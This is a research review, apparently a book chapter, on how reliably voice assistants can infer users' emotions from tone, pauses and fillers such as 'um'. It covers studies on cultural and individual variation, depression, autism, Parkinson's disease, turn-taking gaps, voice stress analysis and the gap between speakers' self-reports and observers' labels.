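| Guessing among seven options | any | 14.3% |
| Bayesian model | new | 22.7% |
| Standard classifier (a support vector machine) | new | 25.5% |
| Global mapping only | already in the fitted data | 40.8% |
| Global mapping and culture | already in the fitted data | 48.6% |
| Global mapping, culture, sex and individual | already in the fitted data | 69.8% |

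The 69.8 per cent figure depends on data about each speaker. For each of the 432 people, the model had estimated 42 individual coefficients (seven factors for each of six emotions) from recordings labelled by emotion. An assistant has no such coefficients for a new user. It could set them to zero, but then it would treat Ben as an average speaker.

Even the 40.8 per cent overstates how well the model would do on a stranger's voice. The global model had already been given those recordings with their correct labels. It also had a separate intercept for each collection, which could reflect how common each emotion was there. A voice assistant couldn't use such intercepts, because its users aren't sorted into collections.

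Among the published figures, 22.7 per cent is the closest to what this method would achieve with a stranger. Corrected for guessing in the same way as the listeners' scores, it is only 0.10. Machines may be able to do better than this, because the researchers wanted to learn how voices differ and chose seven interpretable factors over richer descriptions of the sound that might have predicted more accurately.

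### Culture, microphones and acting

The recordings came mostly from actors. Van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri note that if actors rely on shared stereotypes, their recordings should be more alike than everyday speech, yet the global mapping contributed only about a quarter. So everyday speech might plausibly vary even more, but their data can't confirm this because even the collections described as spontaneous relied heavily on actors.

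Culture is also hard to separate from the way each team worked. Most collections came from one country and one language, so a difference between Dutch and Indian recordings might come from culture or from the microphones, the sentences or the instructions to the speakers. A model with separate coefficients for each collection fitted better than one with separate coefficients for each culture. The researchers suspect this is because teams often recruit from one city or university, and so from a narrower social group than a whole country. Differences in recording and directing could produce the same result. Liang's recordings avoid this problem because the Dutch and Korean teams used the same acting technique and recording procedure.

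The evidence for individual differences is stronger, because they also appear when everyone records in the same way. Major and Chatterjee analysed one of the 24 collections, in which 24 professional actors in Toronto spoke two seven-syllable sentences, such as "Kids are talking by the door", in a neutral North American accent. Each actor performed every emotion except neutral at both normal and strong intensity, and recorded each version twice, for a total of 1,440 recordings.

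The researchers measured each performance against the same actor's neutral speech. At normal intensity, the emotion, the actor's sex, the sentence and the repetition together explained 51 per cent of the variation in average loudness. That rose to 85 per cent when the model also accounted for each actor voicing each emotion in their own way. For average pitch the figures were 75 and 93 per cent, so the actors differed less in their use of pitch than in their use of loudness.

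The actors changed their voices by different amounts for the same emotion. Each actor's neutral speech was the baseline, so these differences cannot be due only to some people having louder voices. Calibrating an assistant to a user's neutral voice would therefore remove only some of the variation between people.

The baseline did not remove differences between the sexes either. Women raised their pitch further above neutral than men did, while men varied their pitch more in most of the strong performances. The same actor was also not fully consistent between takes, as average pitch at normal intensity was higher in the second take than in the first. Some results did not match the textbook profiles. Frightened speech varied less in pitch than the researchers had predicted, and sad sentences were not significantly longer than happy ones, perhaps because of the timing instructions the actors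 received.

### Voices far from the average

Van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri included only healthy adults, but a voice assistant will also have users whose ordinary speech is unusually slow, quiet or flat. Stress alone can change how people express emotion. In *How Psychological Stress Affects Emotional Prosody*, stressed speakers used a narrower range of pitch when they expressed happiness or pleasant surprise. Depression, autism and Parkinson's disease can have longer-lasting effects.

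#### Depression

For *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression* (2026), Menne, Dörr and colleagues recorded 64 patients with major depression and 71 healthy people at hospitals in Aachen and Oldenburg, Germany. Each participant told one positive and one negative story. Patients paused for longer than healthy people at both sites. Shimmer (unsteadiness in loudness) and jitter (unsteadiness in pitch) were less dependable markers. During the negative story, both were higher in patients than in healthy people in Aachen but lower in Oldenburg. The researchers attribute this to differences in recording conditions.

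They also trained models to detect depression in the Aachen recordings and tested them in Oldenburg. The AUC was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient would score higher than a randomly chosen healthy person 63 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. A model in the team's earlier study, which used only Aachen participants, had reached 0.93, so most of the advantage over chance disappeared when the team tested at a second hospital.

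In *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health*, Menne and colleagues review 56 studies of depression, which most often report slower, quieter and flatter speech with more or longer pauses. This is close to the textbook profile of sadness. A recogniser tuned to the average speaker would probably label many depressed users as sad whatever they were discussing, although the review did not test one. The label might describe their mood correctly, but an assistant would be wrong to take it as a reaction to its latest answer.

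Changes within one person's voice may be more informative than differences between people, but they don't always go in the expected direction. *Speech Features as Predictors of Momentary Depression Severity* followed patients during sleep deprivation therapy. When the patients felt better, they spoke faster and paused for less time, as expected, but their pitch also varied less. An assistant that treated more varied pitch as a sign of a better mood would tend to infer that these patients' mood had worsened when it had improved.

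#### Autism

For *How neurotypical listeners recognize emotions expressed through vocal cues* (Gibson, Schmidt-Kassow and Paulmann, 2023), six autistic and six non-autistic volunteers spoke neutral sentences, such as "The fence was painted brown", in six emotional tones. The researchers did not select the recordings for how clearly they conveyed the emotion. The autistic speakers took an average of 2.8 seconds per sentence, compared with 2.3 for the others, and spoke at a higher pitch and with a narrower range of loudness. Sex may explain part of the pitch difference, since three of the autistic speakers were women, compared with two of the others.

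Fifty-three listeners then tried to identify the emotions. They recognised every emotion less accurately in the autistic men than in the non-autistic men, and had more trouble recognising fear in the autistic women than in the non-autistic women. According to the paper's abstract, they recognised the other emotions better in the autistic women, but the results section reports no difference. In a follow-up with 24 raters, the autistic men sounded less positive than the non-autistic men when expressing happiness.

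With so few speakers, one or two unusual voices could account for much of this. Earlier studies also disagree. In some, listeners recognised emotion better in autistic speakers, who exaggerated the usual cues but sounded odd or less natural. *Vocal smile is recognized but not embodied in autistic adults* notes that researchers often describe autistic prosody as either monotonous or exaggerated, and *Language in autism* finds no agreement on which measures of pitch characterise it. A single correction for "autistic speech" would therefore help some autistic users and worsen the errors for others. A recogniser tuned to the average might miss pleasure in a man who speaks like those in the Gibson experiment and overestimate the feelings of someone whose speech is more exaggerated.

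#### Parkinson's disease

The effect on an emotion recogniser is easiest to see in Parkinson's disease, where researchers have tested it directly. In *A machine learning perspective on the emotional content of Parkinsonian speech*, Sechidis, Fusaroli and colleagues (2021) trained several models to tell happiness from sadness, each on a different public collection of emotional speech. To score a new voice, they combined the models' predictions, giving more weight to those whose training recordings were most similar to it. They then applied this system to people with Parkinson's and matched healthy speakers, none of whom were in the training data.

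The system rated the patients as sadder, and it was more likely to rate a patient as sad the more severe their disease and speech impairment were. The simplest explanation is that the disease changes the voice in ways that resemble sadness. The ratings alone cannot rule out that patients also felt sadder as the disease progressed. But Biassoni and colleagues, who studied emotional speech in Parkinson's disease, cite an estimate that 75 to 90 per cent of patients develop a vocal impairment caused by the movement disorder itself. More recordings of the same patient would not correct an error caused by this impairment, because it would affect every recording.

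Speech impairments can also make emotions harder to tell apart. Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Design, construction and evaluation of emotional multimodal pathological speech database*, recorded happy, sad, angry and neutral speech in Chinese from 39 patients with dysarthria, which is weakness or poor control of the speech muscles, and 29 people without it. Automatic recognition from the audio was 78 per cent accurate for the unimpaired speakers and 60 per cent for the patients. Guessing would be about 25 per cent accurate, so the patients' voices still conveyed a good deal of emotional information. Results with human listeners are mixed. *The Dysarthric Expressed Emotional Database (DEED)* describes one study in which listeners had great difficulty recognising most emotions expressed by English speakers with Parkinson's disease, and another that found no significant difference between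 two groups of Dutch speakers.

An unusual voice may also make a user sound happy when they are not. In *DementiaBank-Emotion* (2026), raters heard a non-neutral emotion in 16.9 per cent of the speech of people with Alzheimer's disease, compared with 5.7 per cent for healthy speakers. Some of the patients' laughter seemed to cover embarrassment when they struggled with language. A recogniser trained on healthy speakers might label that laughter as joy, and an assistant that learned from the label could then favour the questions that had given the user trouble.

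## Experiments on hesitation, pauses and response time

The user who asked about her cancelled train waited two seconds before she said "fine", and many things other than annoyance could explain the wait. She may have been planning an objection or trying to remember what her ticket said about refunds. She may have doubted the answer, disliked it but not wanted to be rude, or been close to tears after a bad day. English may be her second language. If she stutters, she may have chosen the word at once but been unable to start it. Someone on the platform may have distracted her, or the network may have delayed the sound.

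### Searching for an answer

Researchers understand one of these causes, searching memory, fairly well, because quiz questions isolate it. *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking* (Clark and Fox Tree, 2002) describes an experiment by Smith and Clark (1993) in which 25 students each answered 40 questions in conversation with a questioner. One was "In which sport is the Stanley Cup awarded?" Every correct answer was a single word, so the students had no sentence to plan.

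On average, students gave their final answer 2.23 seconds after the question when they said neither "uh" nor "um", 2.65 seconds after it when they said "uh", and 8.83 seconds after it when they said "um". Before they found the answer, they apparently had some idea of how long the search would take.

Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, repeated the experiment and also tested how listeners interpreted hesitation. Speakers rated how strongly they felt that they knew each answer, and were later tested on whether they could recognise it. Other people then heard the recorded replies and judged how likely the speaker was to know the answer. Listeners gave lower ratings to answers that came late or with a rising intonation. But when the reply was something like "I don't know", a longer delay made them think the speaker was more likely to know the answer.

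To test whether the delay itself had this effect, Brennan and Williams edited recordings so that the reply came after either one second or five, and they found the same reversal. A pause filled with "um" or "uh" had a stronger effect in both directions than a silent one. The judgments of a program that counted every long pause as ignorance would therefore differ from those of human listeners in half of the cases that matter, unless the program also analyzed the words.

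This is better evidence than most on emotion in the voice, because the researchers could compare hesitation with the speaker's own report and with a memory test. But it concerns how sure people are of their own answers to factual questions, not what they think of someone else's answers.

### The dispute over "uh" and "um"

Clark and Fox Tree argue that "uh" and "um" are English words that speakers use to announce a delay, with "uh" for a minor one and "um" for a major one. They think "filled pauses", the name many researchers use, is misleading. Their main evidence came from 50 British conversations containing 3,904 of these fillers. A further delay followed "um" 61 per cent of the time and "uh" 29 per cent of the time, and the pauses after "um" were more than twice as long as those after "uh".

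Trained coders had judged the length of those pauses by ear, relative to the speaker's pace. Critics who measured recordings directly got different results. Daniel O'Connell and Sabine Kowal analysed six media interviews with Hillary Clinton and found that the pauses after "uh" and those after "um" overlapped almost entirely in length. The linguist Mark Liberman then checked a much larger collection of American telephone calls in *Um, there's timing information in Switchboard?*, published on Language Log. Silence followed "um" 74 per cent of the time and "uh" 49 per cent of the time, but the silences were nearly the same length after either.

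Clark and Fox Tree, in *On thee-yuh fillers uh and um*, replied that their theory concerns the whole delay, including the filler, and that "um" takes longer to say than "uh". They also argued that critics should separate pauses within a clause from pauses between clauses, where speakers normally stop to plan. Within clauses, speakers in the British conversations marked 4 per cent of the shortest silences with "um" and 21 per cent of the longest. For "uh", the share rose only from 4 to 10 per cent.

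The reply supports an average difference between the two fillers, but a listener could not predict much from a single "um". Brennan and Williams had also found no support for a difference in meaning between them.

Researchers also disagree about whether people produce fillers for the listener's benefit. Ian Finlayson and Martin Corley found that people were no more disfluent in dialogue than when speaking alone, which suggests that much hesitation is a by-product of planning. Clark and Fox Tree point to pronunciations such as "thee-yuh" for "the, uh", which a speaker can produce only by planning the "uh" before starting to say "the". Both may be right, since a speaker can plan a filler without intending it for a listener.

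Whichever side is right, a filler is little help in working out why the speaker delayed. Two speakers in the British conversations used one without being unhappy with what the other person had just said. A guest offered vermouth, whisky or wine replied "uh, oh dear" because she could not decide. An applicant at the end of an interview said "now I have to see the uh", and the interviewer gave the name of the person she was to see next.

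### Gaps between speakers

An assistant needs to know the normal response time before it can judge a reply slow. In *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, Stivers and colleagues (2009) timed answers to yes-or-no questions in recordings of everyday conversation in ten languages. The average gap was 208 milliseconds, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, and ranged from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 469 in Danish. A later comparison of 24 languages, cited in *Human turn-taking development*, found an average of 59 milliseconds.

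These gaps between questions and answers are shorter than the time it takes to prepare even a simple utterance, which is at least 600 milliseconds. People must therefore start planning their answer while the other person is still talking.

Two seconds is a long wait by any of these averages. Whether a shorter delay is unusual depends on the language, because a typical gap in Danish is nearly half a second longer than the Japanese average. The differences may be larger in other communities. *Expanded transition spaces* describes conversations in Garrwa, an Aboriginal Australian language, that seemed slower overall than most in the research literature, with longer silences between speakers.

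In the ten-language study, people also replied faster when the questioner was looking at them, and they confirmed what the questioner had asked faster than they denied it. The idea that a slow reply signals reluctance is usually based on this last difference. But a few very slow refusals would raise the average even if most refusals came as quickly as acceptances.

### Delay and reluctance

Kendrick and Torreira (2015), in *The Timing and Construction of Preference*, therefore looked at the full range of timings. They collected 195 replies to requests, offers, invitations and suggestions in English telephone calls, 123 of them acceptances and 72 refusals. Conversation analysts call these "preferred" and "dispreferred" replies. The terms refer to what social convention favours, not to what anyone wants. Bögels, Kendrick and Levinson (2015), in *Never Say No … How the Brain Interprets the Pregnant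 Pause in Conversation*, give the example of someone who feels obliged to offer the last chocolate while hoping that nobody takes it.

The table shows how often different kinds of reply were refusals. The refusal rate for slow replies follows from the percentages that Kendrick and Torreira report.

| How the reply began | Share that were refusals |
|---|---|
| All replies | 37% |
| With "well" | 78% |
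| With "um" | 67% |
| With an in-breath | 60% |
| With none of these | 21% |
| First word after more than about 700 milliseconds | 62% |

So a slow start was about as informative as an "um", and less informative than the word "well", which an assistant could read in a transcript. Most refusals were not slow. The most common gap before the first word was about 250 milliseconds for both refusals and acceptances. An assistant that treated every reply slower than 700 milliseconds as a refusal would have missed 54 of the 72 refusals, and 11 of the 29 replies it picked out would have been acceptances. Kendrick and Torreira write that very late replies are refusals "with very few exceptions", which seems too strong given these numbers.

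Some of the slow acceptances were half-hearted, though. Just over a quarter of all acceptances came with some reservation, and an unreserved "yes" was less likely after a gap of more than 300 milliseconds. But people with reservations aren't always reluctant. One woman took 563 milliseconds to agree to a Sunday visit and added "as far as I know" because she still had to check with her husband.

#### What listeners infer from a silence

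Listeners readily take a delay before an answer as a sign of unwillingness. In an experiment by Roberts, Francis and Morgan (2006), described by Kendrick and Torreira, people heard simulated telephone calls in which one friend asks "Can you give me a ride over there?" and the other says "Sure!" after a silence of 0, 600 or 1,200 milliseconds. The longer the silence, the less willing the second friend seemed.

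*Judgments Concerning the Valence of Inter-Turn Silence* (Roberts, Margutti and Takano, 2011) repeated this in the United States, Italy and Japan, with both requests and opinions that the second speaker agreed with. Ratings fell as silences grew longer in all three languages. Japanese listeners were the most tolerant of long pauses and Italians the least, even though Japanese had the shortest average gap in the ten-language comparison. A language's average gap is therefore a poor guide to how its speakers will judge a delay.

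The effect also appears in Mandarin. In *Silence Also Speaks*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2025) had 48 listeners judge replies of "okay" to 24 requests. The replies came after gaps of 200 to 950 milliseconds. In two further experiments the reply was "not okay" or "let's talk later". The gap affected judgements of all three replies, most strongly for "okay" and least for "let's talk later". Participants did not take that phrase as negative, although some scholars regard it as a polite refusal in Chinese.

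These experiments establish that people in several cultures share a rule of thumb that silence signals reluctance. They cannot show whether the listeners were right, because the researchers inserted the silences themselves and there was no real reluctance to detect. The telephone calls suggest that the rule is correct somewhat more often than not.

Brain responses to delayed answers fit this modest estimate. Bögels and colleagues took 120 requests, offers, proposals and invitations from real Dutch telephone calls and added a "yes" or "no" after 300 or 1,000 milliseconds. They measured the N400 in 32 listeners, an electrical brain response that is larger when a word fits its context poorly. After 300 milliseconds, a "no" produced a larger N400 than a "yes". After 1,000 milliseconds the difference disappeared, which suggests that listeners had stopped expecting a "yes" but had not come to expect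 a "no".

#### Accents, background noise and network delay

People adjust their judgement when they know of another reason for a pause. In *Pause Length and Differences in Cognitive State Attribution in Native and Non-Native Speakers* (Matzinger et al., 2023), 100 Polish listeners rated native Polish speakers and Chinese learners of Polish. Native speakers seemed less willing to grant a request when they paused for 1.2 seconds instead of 0.2, but learners did not. The listeners made no such allowance for learners when rating knowledge and confidence. The University of Vienna (2025) reports the same pattern among 100 Chinese listeners who heard native Chinese speakers and Polish learners of Chinese.

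An assistant trained on observer labels from listeners like these would probably learn to make the same allowance when judging willingness and to underrate what second-language speakers know. The label "unsure" might be accurate for a learner who is searching for a word, but the assistant could wrongly conclude that he is unsure of the facts.

In an experiment with 28 German listeners, Kohtz and Niebuhr (2017, *How Long is Too Long?*) found that perceived willingness fell mainly once a pause exceeded 600 milliseconds. It also depended on whether the pause contained silence, breathing or café noise. A noise filter that replaces breathing or café noise with silence would remove information that people use.

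Subtracting transmission time from a gap on a Zoom call would not recover the gap the speaker would have left in person. Gaps between speakers average about 490 milliseconds on Zoom, compared with 135 face to face. Transmission accounts for only 30 to 70 milliseconds of the difference, and the rest may come from the way even a small delay disturbs the rhythm of conversation.

Some silences are deliberate, but it is difficult to know their purpose. *Characteristics of silence among Chinese people in intercultural communication*, an interview study, lists respect, dissatisfaction, opposition and cautious reserve among the possible meanings. One interviewee described a business dinner at which a foreign guest told an inappropriate joke. The interviewee kept quiet and smiled politely to avoid making things more awkward.

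### Voice stress analysis

Speakers also tend to pause longer before lies than before true answers, according to earlier research that Bögels and colleagues cite, and listeners can notice this when trying to tell the two apart. Companies have made far bolder claims for voice stress analysis products, which supposedly detect lies by picking up traces of stress that a speaker cannot control. One common version looks for a faint tremor of roughly 8 to 12 cycles per second in the muscles that produce the voice, which is supposed to weaken under stress.

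In 2008, Kelly Damphousse described a field test of two such programs in the *NIJ Journal*, a magazine of the US Department of Justice. His team interviewed more than 300 people who had recently been brought to the Oklahoma County jail. They asked about recent drug use, ran the recordings through the software and compared the answers with urine tests. The urine tests gave them an independent check on whether the answers were true, which most research on feelings in the voice lacks.

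The programs detected 15 per cent of the people who lied about their drug use, and wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of those who told the truth. Damphousse put their overall ability to detect deception at about 50 per cent, no better than chance. At these rates, if 20 out of 100 people lied, the programs would flag 3 liars and about 7 honest people, so most of the people flagged would be honest.

The software may still have discouraged lying. Only 14 per cent of the arrestees lied about recent drug use, compared with 40 per cent in earlier research at the jail without the programs. If people lie less when they believe a machine will catch them, police officers can find the machine useful even though its readings are nearly worthless. A company selling an assistant with emotion detection could be misled in the same way if users changed how they spoke because they knew about the feature.

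Measuring stress more accurately would not solve the problem of detecting lies, because someone under arrest has good reasons to be tense while telling the truth, and a practised liar may be calm.

### Hesitation towards a machine

In experiments that Sharon Oviatt published in 1995, people speaking to a simulated computer system produced fewer than two disfluencies (including fillers, repetitions and corrections) per hundred words, compared with 5.5 to 8.8 in conversations between people. The length of what people said accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in how disfluent they were, and a more structured screen layout removed most of the disfluencies. Both results suggest that disfluency reflects the effort of planning a sentence. Current assistants allow much freer conversation than those systems did, so their users may hesitate more, but an assistant would still need a baseline for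 hesitation drawn from speech to machines rather than conversations between people.

The assistant's own timing also affects the measurement. In Smith and Clark's quiz, the silence after "um" averaged 4.12 seconds. An assistant that takes one second of silence to mean the user has finished would interrupt most such pauses and never record their full length. Users who have learned this may rehearse a sentence before they start, or say "um" just to stop the assistant from cutting in. Others talk over a long answer once they have heard enough, so there is no gap before their reply. An assistant could mistake any of these habits for a change in confidence or mood.

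A microphone also misses visual cues that people use in person. *Assessing others' knowledge through their speech disfluencies and gestures* (2025) treats both gestures and disfluencies as possible signs of what a speaker knows, so it shows participants videos.

How much an assistant can infer from a pause depends largely on what it has just said. If it asks which station the user left from and she answers "um... Leeds?", the quiz experiments give it good reason to think she is unsure and to check before filling in a form. If it offers to submit a claim and she says "okay" after a long silence, it can reasonably guess that she is reluctant, but with much less confidence, and a second question would settle whether she is.

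The two-second wait before "fine" is different because the assistant had given her information and had not asked her for anything. The closest comparison is the conversations in which Roberts and her colleagues had one speaker agree with another's opinion. Listeners rated that agreement as weaker after longer silences, but their ratings did not test what any speaker thought. Dartmouth's *When People ‘Click,’ They Respond Faster to Each Other* (2022) describes research that did ask the speakers. Strangers, and later close friends, talked in pairs, then watched the video and rated how connected they had felt from moment to moment. They felt more connected when replies came faster. This links response time to feeling connected, but it doesn't identify an emotion such as anger or sadness, or show that someone who replies slowly disliked the last remark.

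A user's pause might equally mean that she is thinking the answer over. Smith and Clark's students took longest when they had to search their memories most, and a user may well need more time to respond to a detailed explanation than to a pleasantry. An assistant that treated quick replies as approval could learn to favour answers that give users nothing to think about.

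## What speakers say they felt, compared with what others hear

The simplest way to find out whether the user who said "fine" was annoyed is to ask her. Her answer would be a self-report, the most direct check psychologists have on what a person felt. Sensors can track her heartbeat or her brain's electrical activity, but researchers learned which feelings go with which readings mostly by asking people how they felt.

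*Beyond Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of voice assistants, lists well-known faults of self-reports. People who fill in a questionnaire after a conversation rely on memory, so they give the last few moments too much weight, and irritation from the middle fades. They soften their criticism out of politeness, especially when they give it directly to a researcher. They also aren't always aware of what they felt. Asking them during the conversation avoids the memory problem but interrupts them and reminds them that they are taking part in a test.

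Researchers can reduce some of the faults in speakers' own ratings. Asking for a rating straight after a conversation leaves the speaker little time to forget, and an anonymous form removes some of the pressure to be polite. Limited insight is harder to correct, because a tense person may not notice the tension until later. So when a speaker and a listener disagree about what the speaker felt, the speaker may be the one who is wrong. But the speaker has information that no listener has, and if the two sets of ratings barely agree, a developer can't substitute one for the other.

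### Ten hours of monologues

In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested whether models trained on observer labels can predict speakers' self-reports. They know of only two audio collections that include speakers' own ratings of activation and valence.

MuSE (Multimodal Stressed Emotion) is a collection of 273 unscripted English monologues of about two minutes each. The speakers rated their activation and valence right after each monologue, and other people rated the recordings in segments of about 12 seconds. IEMOCAP is a collection of acted conversations. Its speakers watched the recordings afterwards and rated themselves in 2,411 segments averaging about four seconds.

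The table gives the agreement between speakers and observers as a concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), where 1 is perfect.

| Recordings | When speakers rated themselves | Activation | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSE, each segment | Right after speaking | −0.04 | 0.30 |
| MuSE, observers' ratings averaged over the monologue | Right after speaking | −0.18 | 0.35 |
| IEMOCAP, each segment | After watching the recording | 0.56 | 0.78 |

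In MuSE, observers' ratings of how calm or excited a speaker was had no useful relation to the speaker's own ratings. The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) between them was negative, so the mismatch isn't just because speakers and observers used different parts of the scale. That would lower the CCC but couldn't change its sign, which is always the same as the ordinary correlation's.

Timing could explain some of the disagreement. Each speaker gave one rating for two minutes of talk, during which the feeling may have changed, while the observers rated 12 seconds at a time. But averaging the observers' ratings over the whole monologue improved agreement on valence only slightly and made agreement on activation worse.

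The result for activation is surprising, because activation was what acoustic measures captured best in the actors' recordings that Bänziger and her co-authors analysed. El-Tawil and her co-authors suggest that self-reported activation depends on internal cues that observers can't easily detect. Someone can feel agitated but speak quietly, or feel calm while telling a lively story. People may also mean something different by "excited" when they rate themselves. We can't tell from the ratings alone which explanation is right.

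#### What the models learned

The researchers trained an audio model on observer labels from MSP-Podcast, a collection of 237 hours of podcast speech, and tested it on MuSE. They did the same with language models that received only transcripts. The table compares the audio model with one of the language models, Longformer.

| Model and rating | CCC with observers | CCC with self-reports |
|---|---|---|
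| Audio, activation | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Audio, valence | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Transcript, activation | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Transcript, valence | 0.62 | 0.32 |

The audio model predicted listeners' ratings of activation moderately well in recordings from a collection it was not trained on. In MuSE, however, those ratings had almost no relation to what speakers reported about themselves, so the usual test against listeners' ratings would have overstated how well the model recognised the activation speakers reported.

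Imitating the observers more closely would not have helped. A model that reproduced their ratings perfectly would agree with the speakers only as well as the observers did: not at all on activation and at about 0.3 on valence. The transcript model had already reached that level on valence.

El-Tawil and her co-authors tried using self-reports instead, training the same models further on the self-ratings from IEMOCAP. Longformer improved a little on MuSE, from 0.32 to 0.34 for valence and from 0.08 to 0.13 for activation. The audio model got much worse, with its valence score falling from 0.26 to 0.04. The researchers think it had adapted to acted speech, and that this was little use for the natural monologues in MuSE. So developers can't assume that a model trained on self-reports from one setting will work in another.

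The audio model also needed a lot of speech. It scored 0.26 on valence when it processed whole monologues, but only 0.12 when it processed the 12-second segments separately and the researchers averaged its predictions over each monologue. People often speak to a voice assistant for just a few seconds at a time.

#### Watching oneself on a recording

The models did much better on IEMOCAP. The audio model's score for activation was 0.61 against observers' ratings and 0.53 against self-reports, and its scores for valence were 0.45 and 0.42. El-Tawil and her co-authors think this is probably because the speakers rated themselves while watching and listening to the recording. An actor who watches his own performance hears the same raised voice as any other listener, so he may be rating what he expressed rather than what he felt.

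Acting is the other possible reason, since actors try to make emotions clear. The two collections differ in both respects, so comparing them can't separate the effects. Either way, IEMOCAP is a poor guide to a voice assistant's users, who aren't acting and don't judge their emotions by reviewing recordings of themselves.

### When the subject matters to the speaker

The most encouraging result comes from comparing samples by how much the subject mattered to the speaker. Drawing on appraisal theories, El-Tawil and her co-authors reasoned that people might show their feelings more openly when the subject matters to them. They had gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight language model, score each sample from 1 to 5 for personal significance, and told it to consider, for example, whether the speaker was describing something real or hypothetical. They then checked how well the various models predicted self-reported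 valence at each level.

For the most significant samples, gpt-oss-20B's own predictions of valence reached a CCC of 0.8 on MuSE and 0.7 on IEMOCAP. The scores were 0.49 and 0.65 at level 4, and close to 0 and about 0.25 at levels 1 and 2. If this pattern holds for assistants, an assistant could probably judge a user's feelings fairly well when she describes missing a funeral because of a cancelled train, but not when she asks about the weather.

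This result warrants caution because the significance scores came from a language model, rather than from asking the speakers what mattered to them. The researchers checked a random tenth of the scores for obvious errors. The same model also predicted valence best. It may have given high significance scores to passages in which people describe their feelings plainly, which would be easy to classify anyway.

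A CCC also rises when the ratings cover a wider range, even if the model's errors stay the same size. For example, if a model's errors have a variance of 1, the CCC is 0.67 when the self-reports also have a variance of 1, but only 0.33 when their variance is 0.25. People probably report stronger feelings, both good and bad, about things that matter to them, and this alone would raise the CCC. The researchers' finding of almost no correlation between significance and valence is consistent with this, since the significant passages could include both the happiest and the saddest ones.

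Within the significance groups, models that used the transcript consistently predicted self-reported valence better than the audio model did. An assistant could therefore get most of the benefit from a transcript, without analysing the voice.

### Earlier comparisons

Researchers have long known about the gap between speakers and observers. *The expression and perception of emotions* (Busso and Narayanan, 2008) compared the ratings that IEMOCAP's speakers gave themselves with those of untrained listeners. It questioned the then common assumption that the emotion a listener perceives is a good approximation of the one the speaker meant to convey. Busso and Narayanan expected people to be better judges of their own emotions than others are. El-Tawil and her co-authors cite the paper as evidence that the two kinds of label diverge and are difficult to reconcile.

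IEMOCAP's speakers were acting, but Truong, Neerincx and van Leeuwen (2008), in *Assessing agreement of observer- and self-annotations in spontaneous multimodal emotion data*, recorded people while they played a multiplayer video game. The players rated their own activation and valence. Observers then rated a small part of the recordings from audio only, video only, both, or both plus the game content. Agreement among the observers was as low as 0.32, so in some cases they hardly had a shared view to compare with the players' ratings.

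Truong, van Leeuwen and de Jong later trained recognisers on both kinds of rating, using acoustic features and words. In *Speech-based recognition of self-reported and observed emotion in a dimensional space*, they report that self-reported emotion was much harder to recognise than observed emotion. Averaging the ratings of several observers, a common way to remove the quirks of individual raters, improved recognition. But if all the raters take a quiet voice for a calm one, the average will contain the same mistake.

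People's words don't reliably reveal their feelings either. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the emotion labels that people gave their own writing with labels from other people and from language models. Both human annotators and models had significant difficulty identifying what the writers felt, although the models did better than the humans in nearly every comparison. Human annotators did better when they were demographically similar to the writer. This resembles the in-group advantage in listening experiments, except that here the correct answer was what the writer reported feeling, not what an actor tried to express. Giving the models the writer's demographic background also helped slightly.

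The mistake that matters most for an assistant is failing to notice annoyance. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) describes staged customer-service conversations in which a hidden person played the part of the machine, a method known as the Wizard of Oz technique. Participants labelled the emotions in their own messages, and three outside annotators did the same. Of the messages that participants labelled as annoyed or an annotator labelled as neutral, 11.7 per cent had both labels.

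At least 11.7 per cent of the annoyed messages looked neutral to one or more annotators. The true share could be much higher, because the denominator also includes all the neutral-looking messages from people who weren't annoyed. Participants sometimes said that none of the labels described what they felt, while the outside annotators always found one that seemed to fit.

### Satisfaction with an assistant

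A developer may care less about a user's emotions in general than about whether she was satisfied with the assistant. A user can be in a bad mood and still be pleased with the help she gets.

In *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* (2020), researchers working on Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, tried to separate users' satisfaction with Alexa from their general emotional state. At least three annotators listened to each utterance and rated activation, valence and satisfaction from −3 to +3. The instructions defined satisfaction as pleasure or displeasure with Alexa, and valence as the user's positive or negative state in general. The distinction is sensible, but the annotators had to judge it from the user's tone and words. They could hear that someone was frustrated but couldn't ask whether Alexa was the reason.

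*Viola* (2021), which describes a conversational system for Alexa, later compared automatic scores of the same three kinds with users' own ratings. It averaged the scores over each conversation and found no correlation between any of them and the ratings. The paper calls the analysis preliminary. It covered only 12 days in which the system hardly changed, so the conversations may have been too similar in quality for the voice scores to pick up a difference.

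#### Three assistants, two of them bad

Ma and colleagues avoided that problem by making their assistants very different. They recruited 49 native English speakers online, who talked with all three assistants for up to ten minutes each. Participants planned a trip to Rome with one assistant and made up a story with another, while the third played a fortune teller. After each conversation, participants filled in a questionnaire about satisfaction, trust and other aspects of the experience.

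| | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manner | Warm and competent | Flat | Irritated and inconsistent |
| Added delay before replies | None | 4.5 seconds | 9 seconds |
| After an error | Acknowledges and repairs it | Does not repair it | Silent or unhelpful |
| Sound | Clear | Background noise | Background noise and gaps |
| Average satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.84 | 2.29 | 1.73 |

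The researchers made Assistant C bad on purpose. They instructed its language model to be uncooperative, and it sometimes gave irrelevant answers. In one example, it began a weather forecast with "Ugh". They also cut fragments of up to 0.3 seconds out of its speech, and one participant complained that it seemed to stutter.

Ma and colleagues sorted the 147 conversations into positive, neutral and negative experiences by their overall questionnaire score. The 54 negative conversations scored below −1, while no product in an earlier benchmark of existing products had an average score below 0. More than a third of the conversations were therefore much worse than the average user's experience of any product in that benchmark. The differences in people's voices are likely to be smaller when the assistant works properly.

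#### How strongly voices tracked the ratings

In the negative conversations, participants spoke more quietly and for a smaller share of the time than in the positive ones. Their pitch and loudness varied more, and the recordings contained more high-frequency energy, which makes a voice sound brighter or harsher.

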